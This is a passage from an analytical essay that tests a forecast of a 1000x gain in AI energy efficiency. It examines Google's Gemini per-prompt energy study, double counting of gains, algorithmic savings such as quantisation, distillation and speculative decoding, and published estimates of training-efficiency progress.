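The model's logarithmic share is 30% in one order and 60% in the other, and both are correct. One compromise is to average the logarithms over both orders, which gives the model 2.8x and the chip 3.5x. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It treats the model and the chip equally, but the resulting factors don't describe any upgrade that someone could carry out.

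Double counting happens when the model's developers and the chip's designers each measure their own gain in the order that makes it larger. The developers test on the new chip and report 4x, the designers test with the 4-bit model and report 5x, and the product is 20x, twice the real gain. Comparing data sheets can inflate the total further. If the new chip is rated for 4-bit numbers and the old one for 16-bit numbers, the comparison may show the full 10x, and multiplying that by the developers' 4x gives 40x.

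The same could happen in the forecast, since Chen and colleagues list low precision under both accelerators and models. If the same 4x gain from shorter numbers were counted in both the algorithmic 10x and the silicon 20x, the real total would be 250x. To avoid counting a gain twice, anyone checking the forecast would have to fix the order of the improvements in advance and measure each one on a system that already includes the earlier ones. The steps then multiply to the true total, although a different order would divide the credit differently.

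### Google's measurement of Gemini prompts

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a large efficiency gain in a working AI service. Google metered the machines behind its AI assistant, the Gemini app, and compared May 2025 with May 2024. It counted every model involved in answering text prompts, including small models that classify and route the prompts.

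They read the power draw of each machine at its power supply and recorded how long the machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle. For each machine and hour, they calculated:

- Total energy = total power × assigned time × PUE
- Overhead = total power × assigned time × (PUE − 1)
- Idle energy = idle power × idle time
- Active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy

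Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data centre's total energy to the energy that reaches the computing equipment, and it averages 1.09 across Google's fleet. Elsworth and colleagues divided the active energy between the accelerators and the host (the ordinary processor and memory that feed them) in proportion to their power draw. They then added up the energy across machines over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts in that period. They left out training, data storage, users' devices and networks outside the data centre. They consider the energy used by the network inside the data centre negligible for a text prompt.

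The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. Accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours of this, the host 0.06, idle machines 0.02 and overhead 0.02. A narrower method, closer to common benchmarks, counted only the active accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, and gave 0.10 watt-hours. The choice of which components and sites to count therefore changed the result by a factor of 2.4 for the same service in the same month.

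*AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a paper by Google executives (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), reports that the median prompt had used 7.91 watt-hours a year earlier. The fall to 0.24 watt-hours is the 33x gain that Google reports. Elsworth and colleagues attribute 23x to better models and 1.4x to better utilisation of machines. These multiply to 32x, which is consistent with 33x after rounding. On a logarithmic scale, models account for about 90% of the gain and utilisation for about 10%, whereas algorithms account for a third of the gain in the forecast.

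But Google's "models" category covers more than tasks per operation. Elsworth and colleagues include distillation and models that activate only some of their parameters, which reduce the number of operations, but also quantisation and speculative decoding, which mainly raise operations per joule. They also note that smaller models allow larger batches without making users wait longer, and larger batches improve utilisation. So a change of model can account for part of the 1.4x, and better utilisation can account for part of the 23x. The paper gives no method for separating them.

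The split also has no factor for chips. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the whole 33x to software, yet their list of likely causes includes Google's own TPUs. Any benefit from newer chips during the year must therefore be zero or included in one of the other factors. It was probably not large, since Google's data centres deliver about six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, an average gain of 1.4x a year. If the 23x includes a gain of that size, models still account for about 16x.

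The study's emissions data offer a rough check. Emissions per prompt from sources other than purchased electricity, chiefly hardware manufacture, fell 36x, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. Energy per prompt fell by nearly the same factor, so Gemini's machines seem to have drawn about as much power as before while spending far less time on each prompt. Lighter models or faster chips would have this effect, so the data don't show how much each contributed. They do suggest that the gain did not come only from better cooling or a lower PUE.

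### Doubts about the 33x

There are good reasons not to compare Google's reported gains directly with the ten-year forecast by Chen and colleagues. Google reports a 33x gain in one year, which is about half of 1000x on a logarithmic scale. It attributes a factor of 23x to models alone, more than twice what Chen and colleagues expect from algorithms over the full ten years.

The most serious problem is how Google computes the median. Elsworth and colleagues calculate each model's average energy per prompt, rank the models by that average, and find the model that serves the middle prompt. They report that model's average as the median, rather than ranking individual prompts by energy. The result can therefore jump when traffic moves between models. Suppose a large model uses 8 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.25. If the large model serves 51% of prompts, the median is 8 watt-hours.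 If its share drops to 49%, the median is 0.25, a 32x gain, although the mean has fallen by only 4% and neither model has become more efficient.

Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the 33x arose this way, because Google has not published the models' shares of traffic. Some shift towards smaller models is likely, since Elsworth and colleagues name the distilled models Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite among the sources of the gain. Such a shift is a real saving if the smaller model answers equally well, but the median can greatly exaggerate the saving, or miss it entirely if the shift happens away from the middle of the ranking.

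Elsworth and colleagues argue for the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, which makes the mean a poor guide to a typical user's impact. Mytton, reviewing the study in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, accepts this choice but would also like to see percentiles and energy per token. The mean is better for forecasting energy per unit of work, however, because total energy is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts. The mean and median can differ widely. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most energy-intensive 10% of requests drew about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts gave a total 3.4 times too low, partly because one prompt can set off several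 calls to a model. They assumed the mix of requests, so these numbers are only indicative, but energy-intensive requests, which have little effect on a median, clearly matter for the total.

The prompts may also have changed. Mytton notes that Google never defines a prompt precisely, and *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists the study as a fleetwide measurement without query length, hardware or model mix. The Decoder, an AI news site, criticised the exclusion of images, video and document analysis, and found it unclear whether the figures include reasoning models. It also reported that Google's AI products processed 980 trillion tokens in June 2025, more than double the total for May, probably because of reasoning models. If so, the workload was changing quickly just as the measurement ended. Writing for Google, Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in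 a footnote to *How much energy does Google’s AI use?* (2025) that energy per median prompt may change with new models, new architectures and user behaviour. They don't estimate how much of the 33x came from such changes.

The 33x is also a gain in prompts per joule, which can't be converted into solved tasks per joule without a quality threshold. Vahdat and Dean write that the gain came with "higher quality responses", and Vahdat and colleagues repeat this in 2026, but neither publication gives test scores for the two dates. If they are right and the prompts were equally hard, the gain at fixed capability was larger than 33x, because the 2025 models could have matched the old quality with even less energy. The gain was smaller if people sent easier prompts in 2025, or if small models gave worse answers to hard ones.

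The starting point also looks unusually high. Elsworth and colleagues review earlier figures, including an estimate of 3 watt-hours for a GPT-3.5 prompt and a measurement of 4 watt-hours for BLOOM, an open 2022 model that handled one prompt at a time. Measurement boundaries differ, but Gemini's 7.91 watt-hours in May 2024 is about twice the BLOOM figure, even though a large commercial service can save energy by batching prompts. The end point is less surprising. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt, without explaining the method. Google may therefore have spent much of the year catching up with what was already possible elsewhere. From a baseline of 3 watt-hours to the same end point, the gain would have been 12.5x.

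A gain of this kind is hard to repeat. A second year at 33x would have brought the median prompt to 0.007 watt-hours by May 2026 and completed the full 1000x in two years. Vahdat and Dean warn that the results are not "indicative of future performance" and that no independent third party has verified them. Google's 2026 publications add no later measurement. Vahdat and colleagues add only the May 2024 baseline, and Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still cites the same twelve months. So does the company's 2026 environmental report, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. Figures from other companies don't make up for the missing data. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy figures, includes only three developers that publish any per-query figures: Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Mistral AI's figures cover emissions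 and water instead of energy.

The study is still good evidence that changes in models and serving can cut the energy used for a common task by a large factor within a year. But it is close to useless as an estimate of the annual rate of progress, because it has only two data points, relies on a statistic that can change abruptly, and doesn't hold quality fixed.

### Amdahl's law for energy

Google's breakdown of the 0.24 watt-hours is more useful for the forecast than the 33x, because it shows how much a better accelerator could save by itself. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that can't run faster limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. The same reasoning applies to energy. If a component uses a share *f* of the energy and becomes *k* times more efficient, while everything else stays the same, then:

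Total gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*)

Accelerators use 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours, so *f* is 0.58. If they become 20 times more efficient, their energy falls to 0.007 watt-hours, but the other 0.10 remains. The total is then 0.107 watt-hours, a gain of only 2.2x. Even accelerators that used no energy would raise the gain to 2.4x.

The identity still holds here. Operations per joule of chip energy rise 20x, but the chip share drops from 58% to 6.5%, a factor of about 8.9, so the overall gain is 20 / 8.9, or 2.2x. A 20x gain in silicon can thus sharply reduce the chip share, the term meant to supply the system-level gain. Multiplying 20x by 5x assumes that the rest of the system improves enough to offset this loss and provide a further 5x.

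The real gain would probably be higher than 2.2x, as in the earlier server example. If overhead stays at 9% of the equipment's energy, the gain is 2.5x. Any further increase depends on whether the new accelerator draws less power or finishes sooner. The next table compares two accelerators that both perform 20 times as many operations per joule. One runs at the old speed with a twentieth of the power, and the other runs 20 times faster at the old power. For the faster one, the table assumes that the host keeps up without drawing more power and that Google needs proportionally fewer machines in reserve.

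| Watt-hours per prompt | May 2025 | A twentieth of the power | 20 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Host | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Overhead | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| Gain | | 2.2x | 20x |

The faster accelerator achieves the full 20x because each prompt occupies the whole machine for a twentieth of the time. But hosts already use 25% of the energy, and a host that supplies data to a much faster accelerator will probably need more power or become the bottleneck. For the technologies that Chen and colleagues expect to save energy on moving data, the gain per task will therefore depend on whether designers use the saving to do more work in the same time or only to lower the chip's power draw.

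Algorithmic gains are less affected by this limit. A model that needs a tenth of the operations usually finishes sooner on the same hardware, so the energy used by the host, idle reserve and cooling falls along with the accelerator's. Gemini's energy and machine-hours per prompt fell by similar factors over the year, which is consistent with this. The exception is work that every prompt needs regardless of the main model, such as classification and routing. This work uses a small part of the total energy while the main model is large, but its share could become nearly ten times as high if the main model's energy fell tenfold.

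## Algorithms and models: the factor of 10

To reach 10x in ten years, algorithms need to improve by only 1.26x a year. A model's energy per answer is the number of tokens it generates multiplied by the energy per token. Energy per token depends mostly on how many parameters the chip fetches from memory and multiplies, how many bits each parameter takes, and how much earlier text the model looks back at. Developers have found ways to reduce all three, but the newest models generate far more tokens per answer.

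### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several parallel blocks called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, the 2023 model in the study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, has eight experts per layer and uses two, so it uses only about 12.9 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token.

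Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic more than they reduce machine time. *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) gives a fairly clean comparison between two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI: a new mixture-of-experts model with 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, and its dense predecessor with 67 billion. The new model did about 3.2 times less arithmetic per token, but training it on the same amount of text took only 1.7 times fewer GPU-hours. Sending each token to the chips that hold its experts takes time and energy that a dense model doesn't need.

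When the trained model answers requests, the saving depends on how many tokens a server processes together. If each token picks *k* of *E* experts at random, a batch of *B* tokens uses this share of the experts:

Share of experts used = 1 − (1 − *k* ÷ *E*)^*B*

Mixtral uses 25% of its experts for a single token and 90% for eight. GPT-OSS-120B picks 4 of 128 experts for each token, so it uses 3% of them for one token, 40% for 16 and 87% for 64. In a large batch, the chip therefore fetches nearly the whole model from memory, as it would for a dense model of the same total size. It still does much less arithmetic, so some of the saving remains.

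A mixture-of-experts model usually performs worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but better than one with the same number of active parameters. It also needs enough memory to hold every expert, including the idle ones. The main limitation for the forecast is that developers had already made most of the move from dense to sparse models when the ten years began, so they can't repeat it. GPT-OSS-120B, released in 2025, already activates only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters, or 4%.

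### Distillation and small specialised models

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single correct token. Many developers now train the student on answers that the teacher generates instead.

DeepSeek-AI used the second method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training student models of several sizes on 800,000 examples prepared largely with its reasoning model R1. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

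| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student performs nearly as well as its teacher, R1, and is 21 times smaller. But R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and the student is dense, so R1 has only 1.2 times as many active parameters, and the student does nearly as much arithmetic per token. The 7B student is 96 times smaller than R1, but R1 has only five times as many active parameters, and the student scores about 30% lower on both tests.

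Chen and colleagues think that models 10 to 100 times smaller could match large ones in selected domains. If "smaller" refers to total parameters, the claim is plausible, but the energy saving could be far below 10 to 100 times, because most large models no longer use all their parameters for each token. The savings from distillation and from mixture-of-experts designs overlap, so multiplying them would count part of the gain twice.

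A small model's performance also depends heavily on the domain. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B scored from 30.0% on its worst set of questions to 83.6% on its best, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 66.5% to 89.5%. The small model was nearly as good on easy material but far worse on hard material.

Specialisation could close some of that gap. The best single local model answered 71.4% of the queries correctly, but at least one local model was right on 88.7% of them. A collection of small models with different strengths could in principle handle most of this work. The 88.7% is an upper limit, because reaching it would require always knowing in advance which model will be right. It also counts lucky guesses. If ten models guess independently on a question with ten options, at least one of them will be right 65% of the time.

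There may also be a limit to how small a model can get. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial biographies and found that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By that measure, a model a tenth the size can hold about a tenth of the facts. It can retrieve the rest from an outside source, but searching and processing the extra text also use energy. Models for tasks that need skill but few facts have more room to shrink.

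### Quantisation

Developers normally train models with 16-bit parameters. To quantise a model, they usually divide each block of parameters by a common scale and round each parameter to the nearest available level. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* levels. If the parameters in a block range from −1 to 1 and the levels are evenly spaced, the largest rounding error is 0.004 at 8 bits, 0.067 at 4 bits and 0.33 at 2 bits. A single unusually large parameter stretches the scale for the whole block and increases the rounding errors of the other parameters, so engineers use small blocks or treat such outliers separately.

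Measurements of the energy saved by lower precision differ widely. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a saving of 3 to 3.5x for each step down in precision. Two such steps would save 9 to 12x, which is the entire algorithmic factor of 10. But Abkin and colleagues found in tests of agents that going from 8 to 4 bits cut energy per token by only 6 to 16%, or at most 1.2x, and sometimes raised the energy per solved task.

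Halving the number of bits halves the data that the chip moves, which by itself can save at most 2x, so a saving of 3x or more must have other sources. One is arithmetic. The energy of a multiplication falls roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a chip with circuits for short numbers can save up to 4x there. A shorter running time also reduces the energy that the chip uses just by being switched on. Many servers, however, store parameters in 4 bits but convert them back to 16 before multiplying, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged and adds the work of conversion. The higher figure is therefore better read as what quantisation can save when chip, software and model all suit it, and the lower one as a warning that existing servers may save less.

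Even the higher figure doesn't support the forecast much if developers have already lowered the precision of their models. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B with most of its parameters in a 4-bit format, which can be halved only twice more before each parameter is a single bit. Gopalakrishnan, a co-author of the forecast, sees little room for further gains from low precision. Systems that still run at 16 bits in 2025 can gain more, so the average system may save several times as much as the best one.

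Quantisation also gets harder as small models get better. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that it does more damage to models trained on more data for their size. These models store more information in each parameter, so they lose more when bits are removed. Patel and Han (2026) report in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than would be optimal for training alone, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

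### Cheaper attention and smaller caches

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, in what engineers call the key-value cache. It reads the cache again for every token it generates. The size per token of text is:

Cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

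Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each of these heads stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number, so the cache takes 131,072 bytes per token. The model uses grouped-query attention, in which the 32 attention heads in each layer share the 8 sets of keys and values in groups of four. If each attention head had its own set, the cache would be four times as large.

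The saving from sharing keys and values depends on the length of the text. The model's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes. For a single request with 1,000 tokens of earlier text, the cache is 0.13 gigabytes with sharing, and the data read per token falls by only 2%. With 100,000 tokens, the cache is 13 gigabytes with sharing, and the data read per token falls from 68 to 29 gigabytes, or 2.4x. Batching increases the saving, since requests in a batch share the parameters but each has its own cache.

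Newer designs shrink the cache further. *DeepSeek-V2* introduced one that stores a compressed version of the keys and values and rebuilds them when needed. DeepSeek-AI reported a cache 93.3% smaller than that of its 67-billion-parameter model and a maximum output rate 5.76 times as high. The higher rate is not due to the smaller cache alone, because mixture-of-experts and quantisation also contributed.

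Some models go further and look back at only a selection of earlier tokens, or replace the cache with a summary of fixed size. State-space models, which Chen and colleagues want to combine with attention, take the second approach. Their memory use does not grow with the length of the text, but the summary has to leave things out. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) found them much worse than attention-based models at copying long strings and looking up details in a text. Hybrid models keep a few attention layers for these tasks and give up part of the saving.

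More efficient attention saves little energy on short questions, but for agents that work through long documents or large amounts of code, it may save more than any other technique that leaves the model's size unchanged.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) proves that this need not affect quality. If the small model gives a drafted token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the large model accepts the token with probability *p* ÷ *q*, or always if *p* is at least *q*. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to the amount by which its probabilities exceed the small model's. The resulting text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

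If the large model accepts each token with probability *a*, and the small model drafts *g* tokens at a time, then on average:

Tokens per pass of the large model = (1 − *a*^(*g* + 1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four drafted tokens, each pass of the large model yields 3.36 tokens on average. If drafting a token takes 5% as much energy as a pass of the large model, the saving is 3.36 ÷ 1.2, or 2.8x. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the saving drops to 1.6x. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of 2 to 3x on translation and summarisation.

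These figures assume that a pass uses the same energy whether the large model checks one token or five. That is nearly true when the server handles one request and spends most of its energy fetching parameters. But the large model does the arithmetic for five positions to produce 3.36 tokens, about 1.5 times as much per token as without drafting. On a busy server, where each fetch of the parameters already serves many requests, the extra arithmetic can cancel the saving or even increase energy use. Speculative decoding therefore saves most for a lone user on a laptop, and a large data centre can't assume that the 2 to 3x gain will multiply with the savings from batching.

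### Longer answers

All of these techniques reduce energy per token or per pass, but a user who wants a problem solved cares about energy per task. That has risen since 2024 because reasoning models and agents generate far more tokens. The AI Energy Score project found that reasoning multiplied energy use by 30 on average. Even after a tenfold algorithmic gain, an increase of that size would leave energy use at three times its original level.

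Two tests from 2026 also found that the last part of the gain in quality took by far the most energy. In the test by Panigrahy and Tyagi, the agent that achieved all of its goals used 11.7 times as much energy as the less reliable linear workflow. In the test by Zeinali and colleagues, the most productive model used more than four times as much energy as Gemma 4 31B for less than twice the net value.

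Longer answers also raise the energy per token, because the model reads a cache of the preceding text for each new token, and that cache grows with the answer. If Llama 3.1 8B wrote a 10,000-token answer for a single user, reading the cache would add about 4% to the data it fetches for its parameters. At 100,000 tokens it would add 41%, so ten times as many tokens would need about 13.5 times as much data movement.

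Still, extra tokens can save energy if they let a small model match a large one on a task. A model with a tenth of the active parameters that writes five times as many tokens uses roughly half the energy. Extra tokens help in mathematics and programming, where a model can check its work, but do little for a question about an obscure fact that the small model never stored.

At fixed capability, then, developers will use longer answers only where they are worthwhile, whereas harder tasks at the frontier require them. The forecast doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the algorithmic factor could be far above 10 at fixed capability and below 1 at the frontier.

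### The record of training efficiency

Most long-run evidence on algorithmic progress concerns training. It comes from estimating how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one's performance.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares newer networks with AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, a newer network could reach the same accuracy with 44 times less training computation. That is a gain of 1.7x a year, or 10x in 4.3 years. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a statistical model fitted to many results on the contest's image collection, and estimates that the computation needed halves every nine months. At that rate, a 10x gain takes two and a half years. The margin of error is wide, at 4 to 25 months per halving, so 10x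 could take between 1.1 and 6.9 years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did a similar study of language models and estimated a halving every eight months.

The current estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 6x a year. That would deliver the forecast's ten-year factor in about 15 months. To compare models that never took the same tests, they assumed that each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, with

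Score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The resulting scale lets researchers ask how much training computation a given capability required in different years, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

In a controlled experiment, Patel and Han took one publicly known training method and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain is 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. Better models alone account for 1.24x a year, almost exactly the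 rate in the forecast.

So if Chen and colleagues meant only changes in how a model is built, 10x in ten years would be in line with this experiment. That would be an odd reading, though, because better data also lets a smaller model reach the same quality, and no other factor in the forecast covers that gain. Patel and Han also warn against reading the 3.7x as the full value of better models. Many inventions mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and better data may matter less for large models than for the small ones in the experiment.

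### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track how well their models predict text, and released OpenAI's own record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from OpenAI that they had not trained on. Log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by roughly 2% a year and then 14% a year.

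These rates can't be converted into a time to 10x without knowing how much computation went into each model and how far the loss can fall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for a chart of the computation used. An invented example shows how much the limit on the loss matters. Suppose that ten times more computation always removes 11% of the loss that a perfect model could avoid. A fall of 0.156 in log-perplexity would then take about 9x more computation if 1.5 of the log-perplexity is avoidable, but about 1,600x if only 0.5 is.

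The acceleration may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then reached its products at once, together with larger training runs. If so, the seven-fold jump came partly from delayed research and partly from more computation, which makes it a poor basis for extrapolation.

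The flat part of the curve is more informative about energy. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Over much of the same period, Ho and colleagues' capability scale shows a large rise, from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5. Some of that rise came from models that write many more tokens per answer. Flat perplexity doesn't rule out efficiency gains, because the later models may have been smaller or needed less compute to train. The blog also mentions doubts about the chart, including a change in how the models divide text into tokens and the small amount of test data.

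Anthropic followed in December with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. He also reported that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from algorithms and not just from more computation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

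This is good evidence that algorithms matter a lot at the frontier, but it doesn't give an annual rate, because Anthropic set an upper limit for most models and published no figure for each. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that the largest models could still have used more.

### From training computation to joules

A method that cuts the computation needed to train a model tenfold doesn't necessarily cut the energy needed to run it tenfold. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Generating a token takes about 2 × *N* operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers get the best result for a given amount of computation when they increase *N* and *D* in equal proportion.

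If a developer uses an algorithmic gain in the same balanced way, a tenfold cut in training compute shrinks both *N* and *D* by the square root of 10, or 3.2x. The energy to generate a token then also falls by 3.2x, so a 10x reduction takes twice as long for generation as for training. The table applies this to each estimate, and its last column extends the same rate to ten years for comparison with the forecast's 10x.

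| Estimate | Annual rate in training | Years to 10x less training computation | Years to a model 10x smaller | Model size gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7x | 4.3 | 8.5 | 15x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5x | 2.5 | 5.0 | 100x |
| Patel and Han, models and data | 1.9x | 3.6 | 7.3 | 24x |
| Patel and Han, models only | 1.24x | 10.6 | 21 | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7,800x |

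The square root is a middle case. Developers who expect a model to be heavily used can put more of the gain into making it smaller and train it for longer, as they already do. At the other extreme, a method that lets a model learn from less text reduces the computation needed for training but doesn't change the energy per answer.

The data of Saad-Falcon and colleagues allow one rough direct check. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, answered 48.7% of their queries correctly. Qwen3-4B, from April 2025, answered 49.6% with half as many parameters. Halving the parameters in nine months is equivalent to a 2.5x reduction per year, close to the square root of 6. But this is a single pair of models, and Qwen3 can reason at length before it answers. If it wrote more than twice as many tokens as Llama, it used more energy.

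The same problem affects the estimate of 6x a year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.16 at its high-effort setting, above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning. This counts as a big gain in training efficiency, but part of it comes from shifting energy use from training to generating each answer.

Some inventions also help only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000x gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments and the existing literature explained less than 100x. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computation. They concluded that progress for small models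 has been much slower than researchers had assumed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1x more efficient and one of 10²⁵ operations 4x more efficient.

This is a problem for the forecast by Chen and colleagues, who expect small models to do much of the work in 2035. If a large part of the recorded progress is specific to large models, small ones may not improve at the same rate. Distillation is one way around this, because it can transfer abilities from a teacher model that benefited from scale to a smaller student. It is uncertain how much ability the student retains, and the 7B student of R1 shows that the losses can be large.

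Another estimate comes from prices, which concern running a model. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10x a year. To isolate algorithmic gains, they looked only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3x a year, or 10x in just over two years. This is probably the most relevant of these estimates, because the price of a whole benchmark run includes the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. But Zeinali and colleagues found that two models can cost the same and differ threefold in energy use. Prices also fall because of batching and better serving software, which the forecast counts under systems.

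Finally, models with the same benchmark score can differ in capability. Ho and colleagues describe each model by a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better than the paper's formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A small model tuned for well-known tests may match a larger one on those tests but fall short in ordinary use, which would make the measured saving too large.

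### Whether 10x is too low

At fixed capability, 10x in ten years looks too low. Even the slow progress in image recognition gives 15x after applying the square root. Judging by prices, language models appear to have recently made a gain of that size in two or three years. Google attributes a 23x gain in one year to its models, although that figure has the problems described earlier. Only the narrowest estimate, which covers changes to the model alone at small scale, falls below 10x.

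But the fast rates can't last for ten years. At 6x a year, training efficiency would improve 60 million times, and a model 7,800 times smaller than today's could not hold the knowledge that many tasks require. Several of the savings, such as sparse experts and 4-bit parameters, can be made only once, and the best models of 2025 had already made them. A slowdown to 1.6x a year after the first few years would not be surprising. Four years at 2x followed by six at 1.6x would still give a gain of about 270x, and the total would fall below 10x only if progress nearly stopped by 2030.

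The 10x makes more sense if it covers only a reduction in operations, with low precision counted under silicon and speculative decoding under systems. Or it may be a net figure that allows for longer answers. If every year energy per token halved and answers grew 1.6x longer, the net gain would be 1.25x a year, or about 9x in ten years. That is close to the forecast, but answers would end up about 110 times longer, which is easier to imagine for frontier agents than for the tasks people already give to AI.

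Chen and colleagues endorse neither reading, and nothing in their measure, useful work per joule, excludes any of these savings. Several of the workshop's participants later conjectured a 50x gain from algorithms at fixed capability in just five years. If algorithms deliver a gain of that size, silicon and systems together would need to supply only 20x to reach 1000x, rather than the 100x the forecast assigns them.

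## What past chip gains were made of

Silicon has the largest factor in the forecast, 20x in ten years, or 1.35x a year. Nvidia's GPUs improved by more than that in speed, becoming about 1000 times faster at inference between 2012 and 2023. But the faster chips also draw more power, and most of the speedup came from changes that engineers can make only once. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has published a breakdown of the gain.

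### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip uses energy for arithmetic, for handling instructions and for moving data. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists typical energy figures in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), most of them from a 2014 paper by Dally's colleague Mark Horowitz. These figures are for chips several generations old, so the ratios between them matter more than the absolute values.

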